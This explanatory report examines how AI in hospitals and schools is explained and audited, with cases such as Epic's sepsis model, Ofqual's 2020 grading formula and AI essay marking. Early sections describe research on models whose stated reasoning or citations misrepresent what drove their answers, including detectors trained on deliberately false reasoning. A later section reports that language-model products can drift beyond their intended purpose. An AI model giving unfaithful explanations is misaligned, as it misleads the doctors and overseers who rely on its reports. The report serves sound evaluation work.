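Many medical chatbots cite guidelines or research papers. A doctor can open the source and check whether it supports the advice, which is often more useful than knowing how the model produced it. But a citation doesn't show that the source influenced the advice, because the model may have produced it from its training and then found a guideline that agrees.

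When software retrieves documents before the model answers, a log can show that a clinical guideline was in the input. To test whether the guideline affected the answer, a tester could change the recommended drug in a copy of it and ask again. If the advice stays the same and still cites the guideline, the new citation is unfaithful. The guideline may still have influenced the first answer, because a second document or the model's training may also support the original advice.

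Inspecting the activations seems the most direct approach, since the model's computation takes place there. In one common experiment, researchers run a model with and without a hint, then copy some activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. If the answer changes back to the one the model gave without the hint, those activations carried the hint's influence, whether or not the model's explanation mentions it.

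Another approach is to train simple classifiers to detect false reasoning from a model's activations alone, as in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026). Researchers collected genuine reasoning by asking models to solve problems, and false reasoning by giving them the correct answer and asking for convincing steps that led to it. A second set of examples used a milder cue, in which the user suggests an answer but adds "I'm not sure". The researchers kept only cases where the cue changed the model's answer and the reasoning did not mention it.

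At best, such a detector could warn a doctor that an explanation is suspect, but it could not supply the real reason for the answer. A detector trained on examples where the model was told to pretend may also miss cases where it was not. A hospital that uses a commercial model would normally depend on the supplier to run these checks.

Sun describes a third test, in which researchers make a model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and check whether its answer changes. She found that its results are related to those of tests that change the input but do not always agree with them. Improvements on one test may not carry over to another, so a supplier who advertises "faithful reasoning" should say which test it used.

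### Are the newest models more faithful?

The medical experiments described here did not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so their percentages should not be applied to those models. The figures could be higher or lower, because studies disagree on whether more capable models explain themselves more faithfully. McMillan and colleagues found that less accurate models tended to be more faithful on medical questions, and GPT-3.5 scored higher for faithfulness than two more advanced models in tests by Matton and colleagues. The study of counterfactual self-explanations found that larger models were more faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that weak models explained themselves poorly, but that size made little consistent difference above a modest level of ability.

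Developers' own reports do not establish whether a model's stated reasons faithfully reflect how it reached its answer. The November review *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure and present them differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include them in its frontier safety reports. The review points to an outside evaluation of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues as a possible way to compare developers. It also suggests testing a model before and after the last stages of its training to see whether they made its reasoning less faithful, though normally only the developer has both versions.

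## How do hospitals and device makers meet the requirements?

Doctors rarely see the technical documentation or logs that the law requires. They see a number, a marked image, a draft note or an answer on a screen, usually with some explanation. The fuller documents go to regulators and buyers, and audits have found that the public versions often omit test results a hospital would need. The Epic sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted, performed much worse in outside tests than its information sheet indicated.

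### What does a clinician receive?

The table describes typical products of four kinds, with invented examples of what appears on the screen.

| System | On the screen | What a good log keeps | What the clinician doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | "Sepsis risk 0.71. Main factors: lactate, blood pressure, pulse" | Every score, its inputs and the staff's response | How many patients with this score have sepsis |
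| Imaging tool | A box around a shadow on the lung, "possible nodule, 82%" | The original scan, the marked copy, the software version and the radiologist's report | What made the shadow suspicious |
| Note-writing assistant | A draft note; clicking "no chest pain" opens that part of the conversation | The recording, transcript, draft and doctor's edits | What the patient said that the draft omits |
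| Chatbot with sources | Advice on an antibiotic, with a link to a guideline | The question, the retrieved passages and their dates, and the answer | Whether the guideline shaped the advice |

The factors listed beside a risk score are a feature attribution in words, but the score itself can be harder to interpret. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The model gives scores from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. By one standard statistical criterion, the best threshold was 9, and about 11% of the patients who reached it had sepsis. A doctor would probably consider a score of 12 low, even with a list of factors beside it. A line such as "about one in nine patients who reach this level has sepsis"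 would help more.

If a scan has no marks from the imaging tool, the tool may have found nothing, rejected the image as too blurred, or never received it. If the hospital's archive stores only marked copies, nobody can later tell which of these happened.

The links in a note-writing assistant are among the more useful explanations because a doctor can check them in seconds. They show where a sentence came from, but not why the model included it. They also don't reveal omissions, which Jiang and colleagues describe as more common than inventions in long AI-written texts, with early evidence of the same pattern in medicine. Suppose a patient mentions that she has stopped taking her blood thinner, and the draft leaves this out. A doctor could click every link in the note and find no error, because each sentence is linked correctly. To protect privacy, hospitals may also delete recordings soon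 after the doctor signs the note, and the links then stop working.

SmartGuideline, a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from British clinical guidelines, took part in the AI Airlock, a trial programme run by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), SmartGuideline's answers to 436 medical questions contained no invented information, while a baseline model made up information 23 times. However, SmartGuideline left out relevant information more often than the baseline model. Of 19 trainee general practitioners who tried it, 83% considered its answers at least moderately explainable, a rating that measures plausibility.

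The developers also asked for ten answers to each question. The wording varied considerably, but the answers scored 94% and 97% on two automatic measures of similarity in meaning. Such measures can miss what matters most to a patient, because two answers that differ only in recommending 5 mg or 50 mg of a drug would score as almost identical.

### Which documents support these products?

Every medical device comes with instructions for use. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, a legal analysis, explains that EU device law requires manufacturers to supply the safety and quality information relevant to the user. For the sepsis model, that information would include the patients it suits, the inputs it needs and its known limits. The hospital receives these instructions, but doctors on the ward may never read them.

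Some information is also public. The FDA publishes summaries of devices it has cleared, usually with the intended use, a comparison with an earlier device and an outline of the tests. The EU publishes less. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* points out that only makers of implants and devices in the highest risk class must publish a summary of safety and clinical results, so most AI devices have none. The EU's device database records whether a product is software, but not whether it uses AI.

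Model cards and Duke's "Model Facts" label are shorter and are meant to help hospitals compare products. The Coalition for Health AI, an American group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations, offers a voluntary model card. It covers the developer, intended users and patients, uses to avoid, known risks and biases, training data, maintenance and funding. It also has sections for results on usefulness, fairness and safety. A developer can describe how it makes the model intelligible, but can complete the card without testing whether the explanations are faithful.

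The Coalition for Health AI's model card will probably matter more once the federal requirement for model cards ends. A small hospital's contract could require a completed card with every new version, which would be much easier than writing its own questions.

### How complete are the public documents?

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined all the AI devices on FDA's public list up to the end of August 2024. Of these 903 devices, only 55.9% had public data on clinical performance when FDA cleared them, according to Applied Radiology's *Gaps in Clinical Data for FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). An earlier review of 692 devices, cited in *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI*, found detailed performance results for 46.1%, data on patients' race or ethnicity for only 3.6%, and a linked journal article for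 1.9%.

Evidence from trials is scarcer still. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes an audit by MIT researchers of 1,357 devices that FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. The researchers could link 34 to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Three devices had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the 34 linked to trials.

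*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 imaging products, with results from 6.4% to 60.9%. The documentation specified the software's inputs and outputs for all 14 products, but it summarised the method for only seven, gave the locations the training data came from for five, and described how people had labelled the data for three. Buyers often could not learn from the public documentation how a developer had built its product.

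A test may have been done even if public documents don't mention it. Manufacturers give FDA confidential material, and customers may receive more information than the public does. For example, Dutta and colleagues note that Epic's customers can read the full details of how the company developed its sepsis model. Patients and independent researchers usually don't have that access.

These audits also mostly check whether a document contains an item, not whether the item is a good guide to how the product will perform. A summary that gives a model's accuracy would get credit even if the developer had used a poor definition of the disease, which was the main problem with Epic's first sepsis model.

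### What went wrong with the Epic sepsis model?

Epic, the largest American supplier of health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. This is one of the simplest kinds of predictive model, but Epic kept the details proprietary. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

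Epic's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one case.

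Singh said Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but wasn't wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and it used antibiotics as an input.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 14:00 and orders antibiotics. At 14:20 the model processes the order and its score jumps. At 16:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Measured against those criteria, the model gave 100 minutes' warning, but the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score jumped.

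*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays. It used the highest score in each stay, then repeated the analysis with only the earlier scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis patients the model flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
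| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the last measure, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Some of the drop may be because the model has less information early in a stay. A doctor may also order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis. But a hospital buys such a model to find patients its staff haven't noticed yet, so the last row is the most relevant.

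Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. The new version combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals train it on their own patients. It is harder to interpret than a weighted sum but more accurate.

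*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model in 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Using only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis, the new version still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90.

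To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would need to set the tool's alarm threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. Staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. The scores are also unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis in that period without ever having had a usable score.

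A patient on a surgical ward would have reason to ask how well a sepsis model works for people like her. For patients admitted after an operation, Dutta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.91, 0.84 or 0.60, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A supplier could truthfully report any of these figures on a model card.

More than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 used the second.

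#### Which requirement would have caught the problem?

An explanation of each score might have helped a little. If the factors listed at 14:20 had begun with "antibiotics ordered", an attentive doctor could have noticed that the score reflected her own decision. But explaining individual scores would not have revealed that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes.

A requirement to declare accuracy, like the EU AI Act's, would not have been enough, because Epic's figures were correct under its own definition. A model card with a blank external validation field would have been a useful warning, but the federal requirement for these cards began only in 2025. The FDA might have questioned Epic's definition, but the model reached hospitals without its authorisation.

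A required test by someone other than the supplier would have caught the problem, provided it used an agreed definition of sepsis and only the scores from before clinicians acted. Such a test depends on traceability. The Michigan researchers could run one because the hospital had kept the scores and the times of both the scores and the orders.

Many hospitals don't even check their AI's accuracy. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, cites one survey in which 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed accuracy, and another in which 70.7% of the hospitals using AI had assessed it. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test a new version of its AI locally before relying on it.

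### What have regulators and practitioners tried?

The AI Airlock lets companies test products with regulators watching, without using the results to treat patients. Its pilot ran from 2024 to March 2025. It attracted 40 applications, and four companies completed it. One of them makes OncoFlow, which reads hospital reports on cancer patients and suggests treatments from published guidelines for a team of specialists to discuss.

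To measure the trade-off between explainability and performance, OncoFlow's developers used 12,000 reports on breast cancer patients to compare language models with a rule-based program whose every step a person could read. The program could extract dates and numbers but could not handle the varied ways doctors describe a tumour. The best language model set-up extracted up to 90% of the relevant information correctly. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes a March 2025 workshop where one point from the agency's earlier work was that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is a myth. OncoFlow's trial suggests that the trade-off is real for free text, though it may be a myth for vital signs and laboratory results.

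The developers tried to explain the language models with SHAP, LIME and written reasoning, and clinicians reviewed the outputs. In a survey of 16 clinicians, 44% wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, 38% wanted step-by-step reasoning, and 19% were satisfied with a brief summary. Only one clinician was comfortable accepting a recommendation without reasons.

These results help a designer decide what to put on the screen, but they don't show that the explanations were faithful. Clinicians may also read less than they ask for, as happened with the federal model cards, although they have more time to read in a planned meeting about cancer treatment than on a night shift.

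Workshop participants recommended summaries with further detail on request. They also wanted a standard template, perhaps endorsed by the MHRA, for written statements of how a product works. One of their better suggestions was for explanations to list what the system did not consider. OncoFlow, for example, uses only the written record, which may not show that a patient would refuse chemotherapy or lives alone.

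Another Airlock product, FAMOS, monitors AI tools after a hospital has installed them. It tracks the quality of the inputs, changes in the outputs, and how often clinicians agree with the AI. In tests at two hospitals, it revealed overreliance on the AI at one, and the causes included tiredness, time pressure and inexperience. An agreement rate of 99% could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A hospital could find out which by having a second doctor read a sample of cases without seeing the AI's output.

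A second phase of the Airlock, with seven products, ended in March 2026. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) warns that users tend to check a system less as they become familiar with it, so a manufacturer should not treat human oversight as a fixed safeguard. The developers of one product, the note-writing assistant TORTUS, wanted to establish when such software goes from recording a consultation to influencing decisions, for instance by suggesting diagnostic codes. Across the programme, MHRA found that products based on language models could start doing things outside their intended purpose if they lacked active safeguards, and that their instructions for use would then no longer describe what they do.

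Practitioners have also written their own guidelines. FUTURE-AI, a voluntary guideline published in the *BMJ* in 2025, contains 30 recommended practices agreed on by 117 experts from 50 countries. The practices fall under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. For traceability, FUTURE-AI recommends documentation, checks on inputs and outputs, regular audits and a log of use. For explainability, it recommends that developers first ask users whether they need explanations and of what kind, and then evaluate the explanations with them. Asking first is sensible because some products need no explanation of individual outputs. But evaluating explanations with users doesn't check whether the explanations are faithful.

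### What can a patient find out?

Patients may not learn through informed consent that AI is involved in their care. Doctors generally have to explain the important risks of a treatment and the reasonable alternatives. A program that monitors patients in the background isn't a treatment, so hospitals don't normally ask for consent to use it. If software recommends an operation, the doctor must discuss the operation's risks, but it is less clear whether she must mention the software.

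Some American states have disclosure rules. Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, normally no later than the day of treatment. California requires a notice on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Neither state's rule requires an explanation of why the AI produced a particular result.

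Clinics commonly ask patients for permission before recording a conversation, so patients often know more about note-writing assistants than about other clinical software. They may never have heard of the software that determines whether a nurse receives an alert.

Product information is unlikely to fill the gap. FDA scientists acknowledged in 2024 that few AI products come with information about their algorithms that consumers can understand, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*. Participants in MHRA's workshop thought that most patients want to know, in ordinary language, how staff reached decisions about their health, and don't want technical details.

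A complaint is often the most practical way to get this. In England, a patient can normally complain to the hospital within 12 months, and the hospital must explain how it considered the complaint and what it concluded. A dissatisfied patient can then go to an ombudsman. Under a duty of candour, English hospitals must also tell patients about serious safety incidents without waiting for a complaint. American hospitals that take part in Medicare must answer a formal grievance in writing and describe the steps they took to investigate. None of these procedures specifically requires an explanation of an AI system's output, but a proper investigation of the sepsis case would have to cover the alert.

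A good reply to the family might read: "Our monitoring software warned staff at 03:10 that your mother was at high risk of sepsis. A doctor examined her, thought her fast pulse was caused by pain, and dismissed the warning. The software's settings then blocked further warnings until 09:31, and we have since changed those settings. The screen listed lactate as the main reason for the warning, but we have not tested whether that was correct." Nearly all of this comes from the log and the staff, so the hospital could write it without knowing how the neural network reached 0.71.

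## How do schools, universities and exam bodies meet the requirements?

Schools, universities and exam bodies seldom explain how a model produced a result. They mostly rely on one person to approve the result and another to reconsider it if someone complains. Disputes in Houston and England, both over formulas older than today's language models, show why the people affected need more than a number. The English dispute also shows that even an exact account of the calculation may not be enough.

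### What did Houston's teachers need to see?

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by how much their students' test scores improved. SAS, a software company, calculated the ratings with a proprietary system called EVAAS. Education Week (2017) reports that teachers could lose their jobs over these ratings, although neither they nor the district could see how SAS calculated them. The teachers' union sued in 2014.

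The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlines the method. SAS compared the average improvement of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and the school district sorted teachers into five ratings.

Suppose a teacher's students improved by 3 points less than the state average. With a standard error of 1.51, her index is −3 / 1.51 = −1.99 and her rating is "below", but with a standard error of 1.49, her index is −2.01 and her rating is "well below". The district considered teachers ineffective if their index was below about −2, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of them, so she could lose her job because of a tiny error.

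Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. They could not recalculate their scores, because SAS kept its code secret and each score depended on other teachers' students. The district did not check the scores either. Even the teachers' expert witness, who had much more access, failed to reproduce them. If someone found a mistake in one teacher's data, the district would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores.

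The court compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers had won because the laboratory's samples no longer existed, so nobody could retest them. In May 2017 the court let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go ahead. It rejected their other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions, because the US Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools.

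The teachers' main problem was therefore traceability. They needed the data and the means to repeat the calculation, and a better description of the method would not have helped. The court reasoned that if a public body can't make a secret formula compatible with fair procedure, it should stop using the formula for such decisions. The court did not propose to make SAS reveal its trade secrets.

The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that remained unverifiable. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, it also agreed to set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals, and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

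### Why did a published formula fail in England?

When the COVID-19 pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams. For each subject, teachers submitted a grade for every student and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, designed a formula to decide how many of each grade a school should receive. Exam boards then gave out those grades in rank order. Teachers' grades affected the results only in small classes.

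The formula for the percentage of students who should get a particular grade or better was:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the percentage of students at that school who achieved it in recent years. The next two terms come from national patterns: p is the percentage expected among those earlier students, given their previous exam results, and q is the equivalent for this year's students. The difference between them adjusts for a stronger or weaker class, and r reduces the adjustment if some students' earlier results are missing.

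Ofqual published a worked example in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). At one school, 42.7% of recent students got a B or better in an A-level subject, compared with an expected 38.3%. The expected figure for the 2020 class was 43.7%, and r was 0.89.

P = 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%

The class had 35 students, and 47.5% of 35 is 16.6, so the top 17 would get a B or better and the student ranked 18th would get a C, unless a final national adjustment moved the boundary.

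The school could accurately tell the 18th student that her teachers had ranked her 18th and that the formula had given the school 17 grades of B or better. But she had sat no exam, and most of the calculation concerned other people. Only her rank distinguished her from her classmates, and she could not ask the exam board to reconsider it.

The Independent's *Ofqual suggests online exams could be option next summer* reports that nearly 40% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Protests followed, and the policy lasted only days. Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* records that exam boards then awarded the teachers' grades unless the formula's grade was higher.

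In his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* (2020), Roger Taylor acknowledged that the method had failed to win public confidence even when it worked as intended. He argued that a better algorithm would not have made much difference, because students had no chance to affect their results in a fair test. Taylor had an obvious interest in playing down faults in the design. One fault was that very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be generous, and this particularly helped private schools. But Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also had to withdraw similar models, which supports his argument.

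England's experience doesn't clearly show whether disclosure works, because the details came so late. Robert Halfon, who chaired Parliament's education committee, notes that MPs asked for the model in July but Ofqual published it only on results day, 13 August. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) also found that regulators had not fully communicated the models' limitations and that staff had done little checking of individual results. Earlier publication might have led to a solution for small classes, but students would still have had no exam to sit.

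### What can students see and challenge now?

The table gives typical arrangements for five current uses of AI. Practice varies, and many institutions keep less than the third column suggests.

| Use | What the person usually sees | What a good record contains | Usual way to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | An offer or a rejection, often without reasons | The application, each reader's score and the software's score | A complaint about procedure |
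| Automated marking | A mark, sometimes with comments | The script, marking scheme, model version and examiner's actions | A new look by another examiner, then an appeal |
| Dropout prediction | Often nothing, though a teacher may see a risk and some reasons | The data, the score, who saw it and what help they offered | A request to correct wrong data |
| Exam proctoring | Notice of an allegation | The video, the software's flags and a person's notes on them | A misconduct hearing, then an appeal |
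| AI-text detection | A percentage, perhaps with highlighted sentences | The submitted file, the detector's report, drafts and interview notes | A misconduct hearing, then an appeal |

### How does an appeal against an automated mark work?

Ofqual's rules bar exam boards in England from using AI as the only means of determining a student's mark, as the regulator restated in *Principles of AI use in marking* (January 2026). Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* attributes this to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who makes judgements. It is still arguable whether an examiner who confirms the AI essay marker's mark after 31 seconds meets this requirement.

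Ofqual (2024) published its general approach to AI in April 2024 and last revised it on 16 July 2026. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* welcomes the revision as a sign that the debate has moved from whether AI has a place in assessment to how to adopt it responsibly. Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, has been more cautious about using AI for marking. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that he told MPs students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark. He also warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker.

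The existing appeals process lets a school challenge a mark without understanding how the original marker reached it. The school can get a copy of the student's marked script and ask for a review, in which another examiner looks for errors. The reviewer changes the mark only if no examiner could reasonably have given it. If the school still disagrees, it can appeal to the exam board and then ask Ofqual to check whether the board followed its procedures.

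If any mark from 16 to 19 were reasonable for the student's essay, her 17 would stand, even though the model had given it for length. If the reasonable range were 19 to 21, the reviewer would raise her mark without learning anything about the model. Human review can therefore correct an unreasonable mark without an explanation of how the model chose it, but it may not reveal that the model rewards padding.

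Since late 2023, Texas's education agency has used software to score most written answers in state tests, with people scoring about a quarter of them. Families can ask for a person to rescore a test for a $50 fee, which the state waives if the score goes up. The fee may still discourage poorer families from asking.

### How does feedback differ from a justification?

A teaching explanation tells a student how to improve, while a justification gives the reasons for a mark. Suppose an essay loses marks because it is 200 words too short. A comment about missing evidence in the second paragraph may help the student write a better essay, but it misstates the reason for the mark. Telling the student that the essay was too short would accurately justify the mark but would do little to help the student improve.

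A good human examiner's reasons for a mark often also serve as advice on how to improve. If the marking scheme gives three marks for evidence and the student gets one, she can see both what went wrong and what to work on. An AI model may not follow such a scheme, so an exam board should state whether the model's comments are advice or reasons for the mark. The board can test advice by finding out whether students who follow it write better essays. It has to test reasons against the model, for example with an ablation test.

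In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sentences identified as influencing a model's rating of a teacher actually affected that rating. They used 6,005 fifteen-minute segments of American primary school maths lessons, in which trained observers had rated the teacher's feedback to students from 1 to 7. They trained eight small models on 4,775 of them and used SHAP to find the sentences in the transcript that most influenced each score. They also asked nine large language models to rate the lessons and list the ten most influential sentences. On the remaining 1,230 segments, they deleted the chosen sentences one by one and had the same model rate the lesson again.

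The table gives the average fall in the rating for each deleted sentence in six of the models. A negative number means the rating rose.

| Model | Who or what chose the sentences | Chosen sentences | Random sentences of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.039 | −0.004 |
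| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The largest effect in the table belongs to a language model, Qwen3, so the table doesn't establish Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' choices. The small models rated most lessons near the middle of the scale, while most of the language models used the full range, so a fall of 0.3 could be large for a small model and trivial for a language model. Rises and falls also cancel out in the averages, so a language model could score close to zero even if it correctly identified sentences that had lowered its rating in some lessons and raised it in others.

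The researchers also deleted the sentences the language models had chosen and had the small models rate the remaining text. The ratings changed much less than when they deleted SHAP's sentences. This comparison was not entirely fair, because the researchers had not asked the language models what influenced the small ones. A fairer test would apply SHAP to a language model and compare the result with that model's own list. On average, SHAP and a language model had only one or two of their ten sentences in common.

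A more basic problem for any school that wants to use such ratings is their inaccuracy. The best model's average error was 0.96 points, the same as if it had given every lesson the median rating, so a teacher would learn very little about her teaching from even a faithful explanation of its rating.

### Can software certify exam questions that AI wrote?

Yaacoub and colleagues, who designed a standard record for AI-written exam questions, also tried to automate the approval of such questions. A language model labelled each of 500 computer science questions with the kind of thinking it required, such as remembering a fact or analysing a problem, and produced a justification for the label. A separate program then predicted the kind of thinking from the wording, with a confidence level for each prediction.

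The system approved a question automatically if the confidence score was at least 0.90, the reasons were complete, and the checks raised no concerns about bias. It approved 198 questions, sent 215 to human reviewers and rejected 87. Instructors reviewed 100 of the 215, accepting 38 unchanged, making minor edits to 41 and rejecting 21. Showing them the record and the explanations cut the average review time from 64 seconds to 44.

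The paper doesn't report any human check of the 198 questions that passed automatically, which would reach students without review. The confidence score measures whether a question demands the intended kind of thinking, not whether its answer is right. A question can clearly require analysis and still have two correct options. If 5% of the approved questions had such a fault, about ten would enter the question bank with a certificate. A university could estimate the actual rate by having instructors check a random sample of approved questions without telling them which ones the software had passed.

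### What can a rejected applicant find out?

Virginia Tech began using AI to score applicants' short essays in its 2025–26 admissions round. A person also scores each essay, and if the two scores differ by more than two points out of 12, another person reads it. This leaves a record in which an investigator can see both scores and whether anyone resolved a disagreement. But when a model has learned from human readers' past scores, its agreement with a new reader may only mean that the model reproduces scoring habits that readers share.

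An earlier system shows the limits of explaining such scores. From 2013 to 2020, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a program called GRADE to help sort applications for its doctoral programme. GRADE was a simple statistical model that used the admissions committee's past decisions to estimate how likely it was to accept each applicant. It showed which parts of an application raised or lowered the estimate, so it was fairly easy to explain a low score. But the explanation was only that the committee had usually rejected similar applicants, which did not justify rejecting them again.

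American universities rarely give applicants reasons for admissions decisions. The main federal law on student records gives people rights over their files only once they have attended the institution, so rejected applicants generally can't use it to see their scores. European applicants can ask for their data under the GDPR. Universities in many countries will check whether they followed their own procedures, but won't reconsider an academic judgement about which candidate was better.

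### What does a warning about dropping out mean?

Early warning systems identify students who may fail or leave, so that staff can help them. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) uses a hypothetical system to show how good accuracy figures can mislead. In the example, 50 of 1,000 students fail a physics exam. The system warns about 80 students, but only 30 of them fail, and it misses the other 20 who fail.

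The system is correct for 930 students, or 93%. A program that predicted that everyone would pass would be correct for 95%, yet it would identify none of the students who fail. A teacher who receives a warning would learn more from being told that three in eight students with this warning fail than from the accuracy figure. Kieser and colleagues argue that the teacher also needs to know how certain the prediction is for the particular student, which an average over many students doesn't show.

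Students may never learn that a system has scored them. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup investigated a system that Wisconsin had used for about a decade to predict which students would not finish school on time. Nearly three-quarters of its warnings were wrong, and false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. Students the reporters interviewed had not known about the warnings. A warning isn't a formal decision, so students usually can't appeal it, even if teachers begin to expect less of them.

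Some systems list the factors behind a warning, but the list can depend heavily on the method that produced it. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on students' activity in five online courses to predict who would pass. They explained the predictions for the same students with five methods: LIME, two versions of SHAP and two methods based on counterfactuals. The methods disagreed about which activities mattered, and the choice of method affected the explanations more than the choice of course did.

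The methods may all be correct, as with the two scores for lactate, but a tutor has to decide what to do. If one method points to irregular study hours and another to skipped quizzes, the tutor might offer the student a timetable or extra practice, depending on which method the tutor follows. It would be safer to ask the student about both than to assume that either is why she is struggling.

### What counts as evidence of cheating?

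Proctoring software monitors candidates through a webcam or records their keystrokes, and flags behaviour such as looking away. A flag with a time and a video clip would be much easier for a student to challenge than a suspicion score without a recording, because the student and a panel can watch the clip and consider other explanations.

Logs can also help a university answer a discrimination complaint. A Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam complained that proctoring software had trouble detecting her face. The Dutch human rights institute initially found enough evidence to presume discrimination, so the university had to disprove it. After the university produced data about students' log-ins, the institute concluded in October 2023 that the software had not disadvantaged her because of her race. It still criticised how the university had handled her complaint.

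AI-text detectors provide weaker evidence than plagiarism software, which links a suspicious passage to its apparent source so that anyone can compare the two. A detector looks for statistical patterns that are common in text from language models and gives a percentage. It may also highlight sentences, but without a source to compare them to, the student can't check whether they came from a model.

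Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays came from a chatbot. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 40 dishonest students and about 10 honest ones. About one accusation in five would be false, although the supplier could truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 1%. That rate may be higher for some groups. In 2023 Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of essays by non-native English speakers.

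According to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026), Bauckham warned in November that students who use AI for coursework without disclosing it could lose an entire GCSE or A-level. On the same day, Ofqual published its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026). Its April advice, *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), covers how exam boards should prevent and manage such cases. In its guidance, the exam boards' joint council tells schools to consider a detector's result alongside other evidence. An accused student has the right to see the allegation and the evidence, to respond, and to be told how to appeal.

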